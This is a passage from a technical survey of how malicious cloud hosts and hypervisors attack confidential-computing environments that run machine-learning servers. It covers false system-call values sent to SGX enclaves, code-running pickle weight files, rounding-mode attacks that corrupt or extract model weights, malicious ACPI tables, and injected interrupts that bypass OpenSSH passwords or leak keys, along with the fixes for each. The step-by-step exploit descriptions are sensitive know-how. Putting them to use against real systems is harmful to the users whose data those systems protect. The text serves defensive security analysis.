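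No such rule gives the number of cores. PyTorch uses it to decide how many threads to start, and Gramine provides it through files that imitate the ones Linux uses to describe the machine. If the host reports one core, the server is slow. If it reports thousands, the server may try to start more threads than the enclave allows. Numerical libraries also use cache sizes to decide how to divide a large matrix, so a reported size of zero could make a library divide by zero if its programmer never expected that value.

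Memory corruption would require code that relies on two numbers from the host being consistent. Suppose a library reserves one work area for each of eight reported processors, and later uses the current processor's number to choose a work area. An honest kernel always returns a number from 0 to 7, but a malicious kernel could return 500 and cause the library to write outside the memory it reserved. Gramine prevents this particular attack by handling the request for the current processor's number itself and choosing randomly from the processors the program may use.

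### Weight files that can run code

PyTorch has traditionally stored weights in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call a named function with arguments from the file. Whoever supplies the file can therefore run code in the program that loads it. In an enclave, that code could read the decrypted requests and send them to the host. The bounded copy that protects Gramine's buffers does not stop this attack, because the file has the correct length and does not overflow them.

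Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only the few kinds of object needed to rebuild weights. Programs can turn this restriction off, and some older models do not load unless it is off.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by containing only data. A file begins with an eight-byte number, N, followed by a header of N bytes. The header lists each array of weights with its number type, its dimensions, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the arrays' data.

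An attacker can't make a loader call a function this way, but the loader must still check the declared lengths. For example, suppose a header describes a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, starting at position 0. The matrix needs 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader has to check that the declared end is exactly that number and that the file contains that many bytes after the header. Otherwise PyTorch might read whatever lies beyond the data in the enclave's memory and treat it as weights.

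The loader must also check the multiplication for overflow. If a header declares an array of 2³² by 2³² one-byte numbers, the true size is 2⁶⁴ bytes, which doesn't fit in a 64-bit number, so the result wraps around to zero. A loader that skips this check would accept an empty piece of data for the array and then let the program read far past it. Loaders often map weight files into memory instead of reading them, so the runtime must copy the header into the enclave before the loader checks it, to prevent a double fetch.

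Neither pickle nor safetensors shows whether the weights are the right ones. Both need the runtime's hash or authentication tag, which prevents the host from altering either kind of file undetected. The choice of format still matters if the model's owner and its users do not trust each other, because a pickle file from a dishonest owner passes the check but could contain code that leaks the users' requests.

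### Worker processes and cached code

PyTorch programs often use separate worker processes to prepare input, and the workers pass arrays of numbers to the main process through shared memory. Since Gramine gives each process its own enclave, this shared memory has to be outside the enclaves.

Gramine offers shared memory only if the manifest enables it, under the name "untrusted shared memory". Gramine's documentation warns that the host can read and change anything there, and that applications typically don't encrypt it. Suppose a developer enables it to make the program faster, and a worker decrypts a patient's scan and puts it in shared memory for the main process. The host can then copy the scan or replace it with another patient's, even though TLS protected it on the network and Gramine protected it in the worker's enclave.

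The simplest remedy is to do the work with threads in a single process. Gramine can forbid child processes, and according to its documentation, Python has a fallback for when it cannot create one. If the program needs several processes, they can communicate through Gramine's encrypted pipes, which, according to Gramine's feature list, open only after the processes have verified each other by attestation. Pipes are slower than shared memory because every array must be encrypted and copied.

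Cached compiled code is harder to protect than an ordinary library because it may not exist when the developer builds the enclave. PyTorch can compile a model into machine code while the program runs and save the result in a cache directory to reuse at the next start. Python also stores a bytecode copy of each module. By default, it checks whether a copy is current by comparing the source file's modification time and size with values stored in the copy, so an attacker can write the expected values into a forged copy.

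The developer can't list a future cache file as trusted, because nobody knows its hash yet. If she lists the cache directory as allowed, the host can put its own code there and the enclave will run it. An encrypted directory prevents this. Gramine can also keep temporary files in the enclave's memory, but each process has a separate set, so if PyTorch starts a compiler as a child process, the compiler's output would not appear in the server's directory. The safest arrangement is to compile the model before building the enclave and list the result as a trusted file.

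### Predictions changed through the processor's rounding mode

Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022), in *Faulty Point Unit*, altered an enclaved model's predictions by changing the settings that control the processor's arithmetic just before it entered the enclave. They did not alter any file, message or system-call result. The settings are not return values, so this is not an Iago attack in the narrow sense. But it exploits the same kind of mistake as the direction flag in the 2019 audit, because compiled code assumes that these settings have their normal values.

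A floating-point number stores a limited number of significant digits, so the processor must round most results. Intel processors have two sets of instructions for this arithmetic. The older set, x87, can calculate with 64, 53 or 24 significant binary digits, known as extended, double and single precision, and a control register determines which. The newer set, SSE, has its own control register, which sets the direction of rounding but cannot reduce the precision. Any ordinary program can change both registers, so the attacker only needs to run the program that calls the enclave, not control the operating system.

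Alder and colleagues first multiplied 2.1 by 3.4 in an enclave with x87 instructions. With the normal settings, the error was around 10⁻¹⁹. With single precision, the enclave calculated 7.13999987 instead of 7.14, an error around 10⁻⁷. A variant of the attack replaced the answer with NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". The MMX instructions share the x87 registers, and if the host leaves these marked as in use, the enclave cannot load a number into them. The calculation then gives NaN, and the program continues without an error.

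The machine-learning test used a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Alder and colleagues trained it outside the enclave with ConvNetJS, a JavaScript library, and then ran it in an enclave built with Intel's SDK. They compiled the enclave's code twice, once with the compiler's normal settings, which mostly produce SSE instructions, and once with an option that forces it to use x87. Each version classified the same 100 images:

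| Version | Host's settings | Correct | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | Any rounding direction | 100% | None |
| x87, extended or double precision | Any rounding direction | 100% | None |
| x87, single precision | Round to nearest, or up | 4% | Mostly wrong digits |
| x87, single precision | Round down, or towards zero | 8% | Every image classified as a 2 |

The 8% is the share of images that showed a 2. At 4%, the model did worse than random guessing among ten digits. Nothing crashed, and the server still returned a digit with a confidence score. A malicious provider could use the attack against selected customers, for instance to drive them to a competing product.

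The result depends heavily on the x87 version, which few developers would build today. Compilers use SSE by default for 64-bit programs, and x87 mainly for old 32-bit software and the high-precision type `long double`. Low precision probably does not fully explain the collapse, since Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with two-byte numbers, which have even fewer significant digits. JavaScript stores all its numbers in double precision, including counters and array indices, so the change may have disrupted the JavaScript engine as well as the network.

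Despite the SSE result, changing the rounding direction can cause errors in larger programs. Alder and colleagues also ran 14 standard floating-point benchmarks outside SGX, with the same register changes. Several failed under SSE when only the rounding direction changed, because small errors accumulated beyond the benchmarks' tolerance. With x87 in single precision and normal rounding, only four passed.

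### Weights recovered from arithmetic errors

The same registers let the host learn some of a model's weights, and this attack works with ordinary SSE code. The processor can raise an exception when a result is too small to store normally. Programs usually leave these exceptions off, but the host can turn them on before entering the enclave and then receive a signal whenever one occurs.

Suppose the enclave multiplies a secret weight w by an input x that the attacker chooses. Let m be the smallest number that the processor can store normally, about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. For positive values, an exception occurs when

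w × x < m

The attacker looks for the value of x at which the exceptions stop. At that point w × x = m, so w = m / x. For example, if the exceptions stop at x = 4m, the weight w is 0.25.

The attacker finds this point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Alder and colleagues needed 1,040 calls to the enclave for each number, because the search starts between 0 and 1 and has to reach numbers close to 10⁻³⁰⁸. In 1,000 trials with random secrets between 0 and 1, the largest error was under four millionths. For larger weights, the attacker uses the exception for results that are too big.

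A real network multiplies each input by several weights, and the test program stopped at the first exception. The attack therefore found only the largest and smallest weight for each input. It recovered all four input weights of a tiny network that computes a logical AND, but only eight of the 16 in a network that classifies iris flowers. It does not reveal a weight's sign, or any weight deeper in the network. If the program first scales its inputs to a standard range, the attacker may be unable to supply the extreme values that the search requires.

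### Repairs to the control registers

Alder and colleagues examined seven SGX runtimes in November 2019 and found five vulnerable. Intel's SDK, Rust EDP, SGX-LKL and Go-TEE did not reset the registers at all. Microsoft's Open Enclave had started resetting them a month earlier, but its fix was incomplete. Graphene-SGX had already fixed the problem, so a PyTorch service on its successor, Gramine, should not be vulnerable to these attacks.

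Open Enclave's fix, which Rust EDP then copied, reset the two control registers. The host could no longer choose the precision and rounding, but it could still turn x87 results into NaN because the fix did not clear the state left by MMX instructions. Alder and colleagues recommended restoring all of the processor's extended state at every entry with a single instruction, XRSTOR, and Intel, Microsoft and Fortanix adopted this. It takes slightly longer than resetting individual registers, but it also covers registers the developers have not thought about.

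The problem extends beyond Intel's old instructions. Keystone, a research runtime for the much simpler RISC-V processors, let the host choose the rounding direction and had no patch as of April 2021.

### What the secure versions of TensorFlow assume

*TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues, 2019) runs TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, on the SCONE runtime. SCONE encrypts or authenticates files according to rules for each directory, and wraps network connections in TLS. The TLS matters because TensorFlow programs do not normally encrypt their traffic end to end. The paper names Iago attacks as a threat, and says that SCONE defends against them by checking bounds and detecting manipulated pointers.

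Those two kinds of check stop many of the false results that Emilia used, such as a length greater than the buffer. They would not detect a plausible but wrong value, such as a false time. Kunkel and colleagues confirmed that, on an honest host, the enclave produced the same labels as ordinary TensorFlow, but this does not show that it can resist a malicious host.

SCONE also disabled loading libraries at run time by default, because an enclave's attestation doesn't cover libraries loaded after it starts. Python can't import compiled modules without run-time loading, so TensorSCONE supported only programs that run the model from C++, although a developer could define the model in Python and export it. This restriction excludes files that the host might replace, but most machine-learning developers work in Python.

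*secureTF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) extended the design to training and inference on several machines. A separate service, also in an enclave, attests each new machine before giving it keys, and tracks changes to data so that the host cannot restore old versions. The paper reports that the system also protects Python code and that four major customers used the system in production. Its checks against Iago attacks are the same as TensorSCONE's.

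Both systems exclude denial of service and most side channels. Lee and colleagues assume that the hardware already prevents known side-channel attacks, and they explicitly trust Graphene and the machine-learning program. That trust is a large assumption because, if PyTorch uses a result from the host unsafely, security depends on Graphene rejecting every false value that could trigger the mistake.

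### A smaller inference engine

An alternative is to leave the large library out of the enclave. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) describes a server that runs finished models but cannot train them. Its inference engine, Tract, is written in the memory-safe language Rust and takes up about 46 megabytes, compared with the paper's figures of 760 megabytes for PyTorch and 1.3 gigabytes for TensorFlow. The server runs on Occlum, and the whole package, including programs, libraries and settings, is about 59 megabytes.

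Models arrive in ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a series of mathematical operations. Tract reads the description and carries out each operation with its own code. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis chose this over compiling each model into a faster program because a compiled model from an untrusted provider could contain code that steals users' data. Running models this way avoids the dangers of both pickle files and cached machine code.

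Even with the small engine, the server still relies on the host. In the first version of SGX, all enclaves share only about 100 megabytes of fast protected memory, so InferONNX divides a large model into parts and keeps them encrypted on disk. For each request, it loads the parts in turn, passing the output of each to the next. This made inference 1.5 to 4 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave. But the server has to read files from the host throughout every request, while a server that keeps its model in memory reads them only at startup. On each read, the server must check that the host has supplied the right part in the right version.

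Rust prevents many memory errors, but it doesn't protect a program from false values. One example is the missing check that the 2019 audit found in Rust EDP. A Rust program will normally stop rather than write past the end of an array, but it will still calculate the wrong answer if it receives a false configuration.

### Whether machine-learning software is especially exposed

A machine-learning server may be especially exposed to Iago attacks, mainly because it runs so much code. PyTorch and TensorFlow include large native libraries written for a trusted kernel, and any of these libraries may misuse a result from the host. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 140 works, describes moving such frameworks into enclaves as daunting because they are complex. The software also requests many details about the machine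 when it starts, and reads many files, as the table of host-supplied values suggests.

Size is a poor guide to the number of flaws, though. Emilia found two in zlib, which mostly computes, and two in the far larger Chromium. Narrow tests may partly explain this, but the share of code that handles results from the host also matters. Most of a numerical library multiplies and adds numbers already in memory.

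System-call measurements support this objection. When Kunkel and colleagues classified 1,000 images with TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version of TensorFlow, the run took about seven and a half minutes. The program spent less than five seconds in system calls, and almost 99% of that time was spent waiting for locks between threads. The only other calls they list are `read`, `write` and one that releases memory. For training, they list only calls for waiting and for managing memory. Chrapek and colleagues also measured only a small slowdown for Llama 2, as one would expect of a program that seldom needs the host.

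These figures measure only time, and a single false answer during startup or about a lock can be enough for an attack to succeed. But they suggest that a model server, once it has loaded its model, gives the host fewer opportunities to attack than a database or web server does. Its network code is as exposed as any other server's.

Emilia's 17 targets did not include a machine-learning framework, and the audits of shielding runtimes did not cover PyTorch or TensorFlow. The indirect evidence suggests that a machine-learning server is about as exposed as other programs, at least to memory corruption. A direct test would run Emilia on a PyTorch server, first while it loads a model and then while it answers requests. Repeating the test with the false values sent through Gramine would show how many of the flaws the runtime already blocks.

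Wrong predictions are more concerning, and a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss them. A classifier can return a wrong label that looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a wrong record from a database may soon cause a visible error. The digit recogniser in *Faulty Point Unit* kept returning predictions when nearly all of them were wrong, and the Java classifier that Sridhara and colleagues attacked with false signals still finished its training. An operator could detect such large failures by regularly sending the server test inputs with known answers. This would work less well against a host that can recognise the tests or that changes only a few predictions.

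## False inputs from the hypervisor to a confidential virtual machine

In a confidential virtual machine, the applications' system calls go to the guest kernel, a trusted kernel inside the protected area, so the host can no longer answer `brk` with a stack address or give two Apache processes the same number. But the guest kernel still needs disks, a network card, interrupts and a description of the machine, and most of these come from the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) assumes that a malicious hypervisor can inject interrupts, pause or resume the guest at will, and control every device presented to the guest.

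Early designs allowed the hypervisor more direct attacks than false inputs. Before AMD encrypted a guest's registers, *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) described how a hypervisor could set those registers to make the guest load a secret from its encrypted memory into a register, which the hypervisor could then read. SEV-ES, the second version of AMD's technology, encrypts the registers, and the third, SEV-SNP, also detects changes to memory, but a hypervisor can still supply false inputs under all three versions.

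*Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) showed that a hypervisor could use virtual devices to extract encryption keys and other secrets from guests protected by the first two versions of AMD SEV. The hypervisor could also falsify the results of the CPUID and RDTSC instructions to make the guest kernel's randomised defences easier to predict. Linux uses the RDRAND instruction to help choose a random address for the kernel, but only if CPUID indicates that the processor supports it. A hypervisor that hides RDRAND and controls the time counter read by RDTSC leaves the kernel with much less randomness. With SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor can check a table of CPUID results before the guest starts, but the guest has to use that table instead of getting the results from the hypervisor.

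### Drivers written for honest devices

A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a particular device. Virtual machines mostly use virtio devices, which exist only in software. To receive a network packet, the driver writes a descriptor, containing a buffer's address and size, into a queue shared with the device. The device fills the buffer and reports how many bytes it wrote. `read` similarly returns a byte count, and a driver that uses the reported length without checking it can have the same bug as the programs that Emilia tested.

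The device cannot write to the guest's private memory, so Linux uses bounce buffers in memory that the guest shares with the hypervisor. The device writes the packet there, and the kernel copies it into private memory before using it. This prevents a double fetch of the packet's contents, but the descriptors are also in shared memory. Suppose a driver provides a 2,000-byte buffer, and the hypervisor then changes the size in the descriptor to 60,000. If the kernel reads the size back from the descriptor when the packet arrives, it may copy 60,000 bytes into the 2,000-byte buffer. To prevent this, Linux now keeps a private copy of what it wrote in each descriptor and uses only that copy.

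The length that the device reports is harder to deal with. In 2021, Linux's developers added a general check that this length did not exceed the buffer's size, but removed it the same year because some non-malicious virtio devices report wrong lengths. Each driver therefore has to check the length itself.

*VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) measures how well drivers do this, using a fuzzer for device interfaces. The fuzzer runs a driver as an ordinary program, using the same library form of Linux as SGX-LKL, and falsifies whatever the driver reads from its device. It found 50 bugs in 22 drivers from one Linux kernel version of late 2020, and the work led to several fixes. The researchers built three attacks from these bugs that a malicious hypervisor could use to corrupt memory and run code in a guest under SEV-ES. They expected the attacks to apply to SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as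 well, but did not demonstrate this.

The hypervisor can also choose which driver to attack. Linux includes thousands of drivers, and a general-purpose kernel loads the matching one when a device appears. The hypervisor can therefore present a rare network card from the 1990s whose driver nobody has examined for this kind of attack. Intel's hardening guide for TDX guests recommends a device filter, which allows only a short list of drivers to start. Leaving the other drivers out of the kernel has the same effect and is simpler if the customer builds the kernel. In either case, the kernel must still run some code to read a device's description and identify it.

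### Programs in the hardware description

The Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI) is a standard way for a machine's firmware to describe the hardware to the operating system. The firmware puts tables in memory, and the kernel reads them to find the processors, devices and interrupt controllers. Some tables also contain small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), because the steps for starting a device differ from one machine to another. The kernel interprets these programs, which can read and write any physical memory address.

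The manufacturer writes the ACPI tables on an ordinary computer, but a virtual machine gets them from the hypervisor. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) showed that a malicious cloud provider can put an AML program in a table and have the guest kernel run it. They had presented the attack a year earlier in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs*. Memory encryption does not stop the attack, because the guest kernel itself reads and writes the memory. Trusting these tables is like loading model weights from an untrusted pickle file, except that the code runs with the kernel's privileges.

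Boot attestation missed the tables because they arrive after the processor has measured the guest's initial memory, which includes the virtual firmware, and signed the result. The firmware then fetches the tables through what Takekoshi and colleagues call a runtime interface, which in the common virtual-machine software QEMU is a virtual device called `fw_cfg`. The interface exists because the same firmware has to work with different numbers of processors and devices. A customer who checks the attestation report sees the same measurement whether or not the tables are malicious.

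Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows. In the Linux version, the AML program ran early in startup, when the files that Linux needs first were already in memory. It overwrote the first script that Linux runs so that it opened a command line on the serial port with full administrator rights. The hypervisor operates the serial port, so the attacker could type commands there.

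In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) points out several limits of that test. The researchers didn't control the hosts in the commercial clouds they used, so they loaded the malicious table from inside the guest. They also left the startup files uncompressed and relied on fixed memory addresses. Meyer works on Contrast, a product that runs each group of containers in its own confidential virtual machine. His team controlled the host, passed the table from it to the guest, and changed a file in the guest's private memory.

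Finding the file was the hardest part, because its address changed with almost any change to the guest. Linux stops a loop in an AML program after about 30 seconds, which is too short to search the memory byte by byte. The team therefore used a 16-megabyte file filled with a known pattern and checked the memory every eight megabytes, so that at least one check would fall inside the file. The experiment proves that the host can write to private memory through AML. Attacking a guest that had not been prepared this way would be harder, especially if its startup files were compressed.

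### Measuring the tables or confining them

The simplest fix is to disable ACPI, but according to Meyer the guest then cannot shut down normally and fails to recognise multiple processors and many devices. A second option is to measure the tables as well, with the firmware hashing them as they arrive and adding the hash to the attestation evidence. Meyer notes that the virtual firmware for Intel's TDX could already do this before the attack was presented, but he found no way to do it in production on AMD's processors.

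Measurement requires the customer to decide which hashes to accept. The tables change with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the devices, so each configuration needs its own approved hash. The customer could instead inspect the tables directly, but Takekoshi and colleagues question who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, and how. Measurement also relies on genuine attestation reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret that these reports depend on from EPYC Milan, AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

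Contrast's developers also tried having the guest firmware inspect the tables before passing them to the kernel. They gave up because the rules became complicated and QEMU's loading mechanism could rewrite a table after the inspection.

Takekoshi and colleagues prefer to fix this with a sandbox for AML. Before each memory access by an AML program, the kernel checks whether the page is private or shared, and refuses access if it is private. Private pages hold the kernel's code and data, while legitimate AML programs need only device memory, which is shared. The sandbox needed 396 lines of C on Linux, and 361 lines plus a five-byte change to the existing program on Windows. In tests on 18 combinations of cloud provider, operating system and processor, it blocked the attack, and all the legitimate AML programs still worked. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and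 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and mostly happen during startup.

Contrast adopted a simpler version, in which a forbidden read returns zero and a forbidden write has no effect. Foing, in *[PATCH] ACPI*, proposed a similar check for the main Linux kernel in 2026. The proposed check reports an error to the AML program and also refuses access if the kernel cannot determine whether a page is private.

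The sandbox does not make the rest of the tables trustworthy. A table that contains only data can still give a false number of processors, which the guest kernel then passes to its programs. A numerical library that mishandles a false core count from a host could therefore receive the same false count in a confidential virtual machine, from a guest kernel it has good reason to trust.

### An interrupt that rewrites a return value

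An interrupt makes the processor stop the current program and run a kernel function, called a handler, that responds to the event. Each interrupt has a number from 0 to 255. Hypervisors have to inject some interrupts, for example to tell the guest that a packet has arrived. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hypervisor could also inject interrupts for events that had not happened, much as a host can send false signals to an enclave.

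The most useful one was number 128, written 0x80. Older 32-bit Linux programs make system calls by raising this interrupt themselves. The handler takes the number of the system call from the register `eax`, carries out the call, and puts the result back in `eax`. When the hypervisor injected the interrupt, the guest kernel behaved as if the running program had made a system call. Schlüter and colleagues used this to log in to OpenSSH without a password:

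1. The attacker connects to the server and enters a wrong password.
2. The function that checks the password returns 0 in `eax`, meaning that the check failed.
3. Before OpenSSH uses this value, the hypervisor injects interrupt 0x80.
4. The guest kernel reads the 0 as a system call number. Call 0 restarts an interrupted system call, and programs aren't supposed to make it themselves, so the kernel puts an error code, −4, in `eax`.
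5. OpenSSH treats any value other than 0 as success and lets the attacker in.

As in the original Iago attacks, the program receives a false return value, but here the value comes from the trusted guest kernel. Checking values from the hypervisor would not help, because the hypervisor supplies only an event.

To time the attack, the hypervisor has to know which processor core is running OpenSSH and when the password check has just finished. It cannot read the guest's memory, but it manages the physical pages, so it can make the guest fault on chosen pages and track the order in which the guest uses them. Schlüter and colleagues used the same method against `sudo`, the Linux command that gives a user administrator rights.

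TDX blocked more interrupts than SEV-SNP. Under TDX, the hardware dropped every interrupt below 31 except the non-maskable interrupt, and of those above 31, only 0x80 noticeably affected a program. Under SEV-SNP, every interrupt reached the guest, including 0x80, and the guest kernel turned 11 others into signals to the running program. One of these signals reports an arithmetic error, and some scientific programs respond to it by replacing the faulty number with NaN and continuing. The hypervisor could therefore trigger the replacement when no error had occurred. Schlüter and colleagues used this method to alter the results of statistical and text-analysis programs in C, Java and Julia.

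### A forged request for help

A second attack from the same group exploited a mechanism that AMD had added to make the exchange with the hypervisor safer. Some instructions, such as CPUID, need the hypervisor's help. A hypervisor normally reads the guest's registers to learn which operation the guest needs, but under SEV-SNP it can't, so the processor raises an exception called #VC inside the guest. The guest's handler looks up the reason for the exception, copies only the necessary registers to a shared page, and calls the hypervisor. The handler then copies the result back into the registers.

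Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found in *WeSee* that the hypervisor could inject #VC itself and choose the reason. Suppose a program has just loaded a secret key into the register `rax` to compare it with a key that a visitor has entered. The hypervisor injects #VC and sets the reason to a type of request that uses `rax`. The handler then copies the secret key to the shared page, where the hypervisor can read it. The hypervisor can also replace the secret key in `rax` by returning the visitor's key, so the program compares the visitor's key with itself and accepts it.

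The handler defended against Iago attacks by clearing unneeded registers and checking returned values, but it did not check whether the program had executed an instruction that needed the hypervisor's help. In Linux 6.7-rc4, it handled 19 kinds of event, ten of which copied data between the guest and the hypervisor, and three were enough for the attack. A false request to read from a device let the hypervisor write any value anywhere in the guest's memory, and a false request to write to a device let the hypervisor read the guest's memory. Schlüter and colleagues combined these to read the encryption keys for connections to an Nginx web server, disable the firewall, and open a command line with administrator rights.

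### Repairs for injected interrupts

Linux's developers fixed the 0x80 flaw differently for TDX and SEV-SNP. A kernel can detect whether 0x80 came from outside by checking the state of the interrupt controller. TDX protects that state from the hypervisor, so Linux checks it and can continue to support 32-bit programs. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor normally emulates the controller and could falsify its state. Linux therefore disables 32-bit system calls, which few cloud programs need, in those guests by default.

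When a #VC exception arrives, Linux now compares the stated reason with the instruction the guest was about to execute. A false CPUID request fails this check unless the next instruction is CPUID. Device requests are harder to verify because a program reads from a device with the same `mov` instruction it uses for memory. To identify a forged request, the handler must also check whether the address belongs to a device.

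AMD's more general defence is restricted injection. If the guest enables it, the hypervisor can inject only one kind of exception, which signals the guest to check a shared page for waiting events. The guest's software decides which events to accept. Guest kernels need new code to support this. In 2024, Schlüter and colleagues judged SEV-SNP's existing defences insufficient. According to AMD's *Debug Exception Delivery in Secure Nested Paging*, a host could also suppress debug exceptions in guests that used restricted injection, so a program in the guest might never be notified of an event that had occurred. AMD rated the severity of this flaw as low.

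The guest can also run a small trusted program between its kernel and the hypervisor. SEV-SNP gives a guest four privilege levels, from VMPL0 (the highest) to VMPL3. A program at VMPL0 can receive events from the hypervisor, discard the implausible ones, and deliver the rest to an ordinary kernel at a lower level, much as a shielding runtime does in an enclave. COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source program for VMPL0, but Meyer wrote in July 2026 that it was not ready for production and that cloud providers generally did not offer it. In some Azure virtual machines, Microsoft supplies the software at this level, so the customer must trust code from the cloud provider inside the protected area.

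### A model server with a confidential GPU

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which an SGX enclave cannot use securely without further protection. A confidential virtual machine can run the ordinary GPU driver in its guest kernel and connect to a GPU with its own protected mode, such as NVIDIA's H100. When the driver starts, it checks a signed statement from the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. This prevents the hypervisor from substituting a fake GPU if the customer's software verifies the statement.

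The H100 can't read the guest's private memory, so everything passes through bounce buffers in shared memory. The driver encrypts and authenticates the weights, the users' requests, the programs for the GPU, and the commands that start them. The encryption depends on a count of earlier messages, so a repeated or missing message makes the authentication check fail. The hypervisor therefore cannot alter a weight or replay an earlier request in transit without being detected.

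Some information has to remain readable outside the encryption:

| Information | Protection | What the driver must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, requests and answers | Encrypted and authenticated | Copy the data into private memory before checking and using it |
| GPU programs and commands | Encrypted and authenticated | Stop if a check fails |
| Number of queue slots that a message fills | Readable before decryption | Compare it with the size of the private buffer |
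| Positions of the next message to read and write | In shared memory | Check that they lie within the queue |
| Device registers and interrupts | Not authenticated on an ordinary connection | Treat them only as hints |

In NVIDIA's open-source driver, a management message from the GPU can fill several slots of a queue, and the slot count is outside the encrypted part. The driver can check the authentication tag only after collecting the whole message, and it needs the count to do that. As a hypothetical example, suppose a driver has room for 16 slots and the hypervisor changes the count to 500. If the driver copies all 500 slots before checking the tag, it has already overwritten its own memory when the check fails. Checking the count against a limit before copying prevents this.

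Newer hardware can remove the bounce buffers. Shen and Qin list Trusted I/O among the features of AMD's later processors. This feature lets a guest give a verified device access to its private memory over an encrypted connection, so the hypervisor can no longer alter the queue in transit. The driver then depends on the GPU's firmware to send correct values, and a flaw in that firmware could give an attacker access to the guest's memory.

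### Fewer untrusted answers and a larger kernel

A model server needs far less adaptation to run in a confidential virtual machine than in an enclave. Its worker processes can share private memory, Python can load compiled modules, and a complete kernel inside the machine handles files, locks and process numbers. PyTorch developers therefore don't have to consider what a malicious kernel might return from `epoll_wait`. The customer still has to encrypt or authenticate the disk and detect old copies of it, and the hypervisor may still falsify the date.

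In exchange, the customer has to trust the whole guest kernel. Asad and colleagues state that SEV-SNP protects the environment but not the program running in it, so anyone who can send the guest kernel malicious input can still exploit a flaw in it. The hypervisor can send such input through every device. An application that trusts a false length may expose its own memory, whereas a driver that does so can expose every program in the virtual machine.

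The risk comes from the interface to the host as well as the size of the kernel. SGX-LKL also runs Linux code in the protected area, but with only seven host calls. A confidential virtual machine inherits an interface that emulates a real computer, including interrupts for 32-bit programs and a language for starting devices. A model server doesn't need much of this, since it mainly uses a disk, a network connection, a clock and a GPU. A customer who builds a small kernel with only those drivers can remove many opportunities for attack and still run ordinary Linux programs.

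Another approach is to run an enclave inside the confidential virtual machine, so that a flaw in the guest kernel does not expose the most valuable data. *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with SEV-SNP's privilege levels. A small monitor keeps the guest kernel out of the enclave's memory, much as SGX keeps out an ordinary operating system. But the enclave still makes its system calls to the guest kernel, so a hypervisor that has taken over that kernel through a driver can use the original Iago attacks against the enclave. The enclave therefore again needs a shielding runtime to check the results.

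This arrangement suits a small program that holds keys or signs messages better than it suits a model server. The GPU driver runs in the guest kernel and handles the weights and requests before encrypting them for the GPU. To keep the weights and requests from a compromised guest kernel, the enclave would have to contain the part of the driver that encrypts them and hold the GPU's keys itself.
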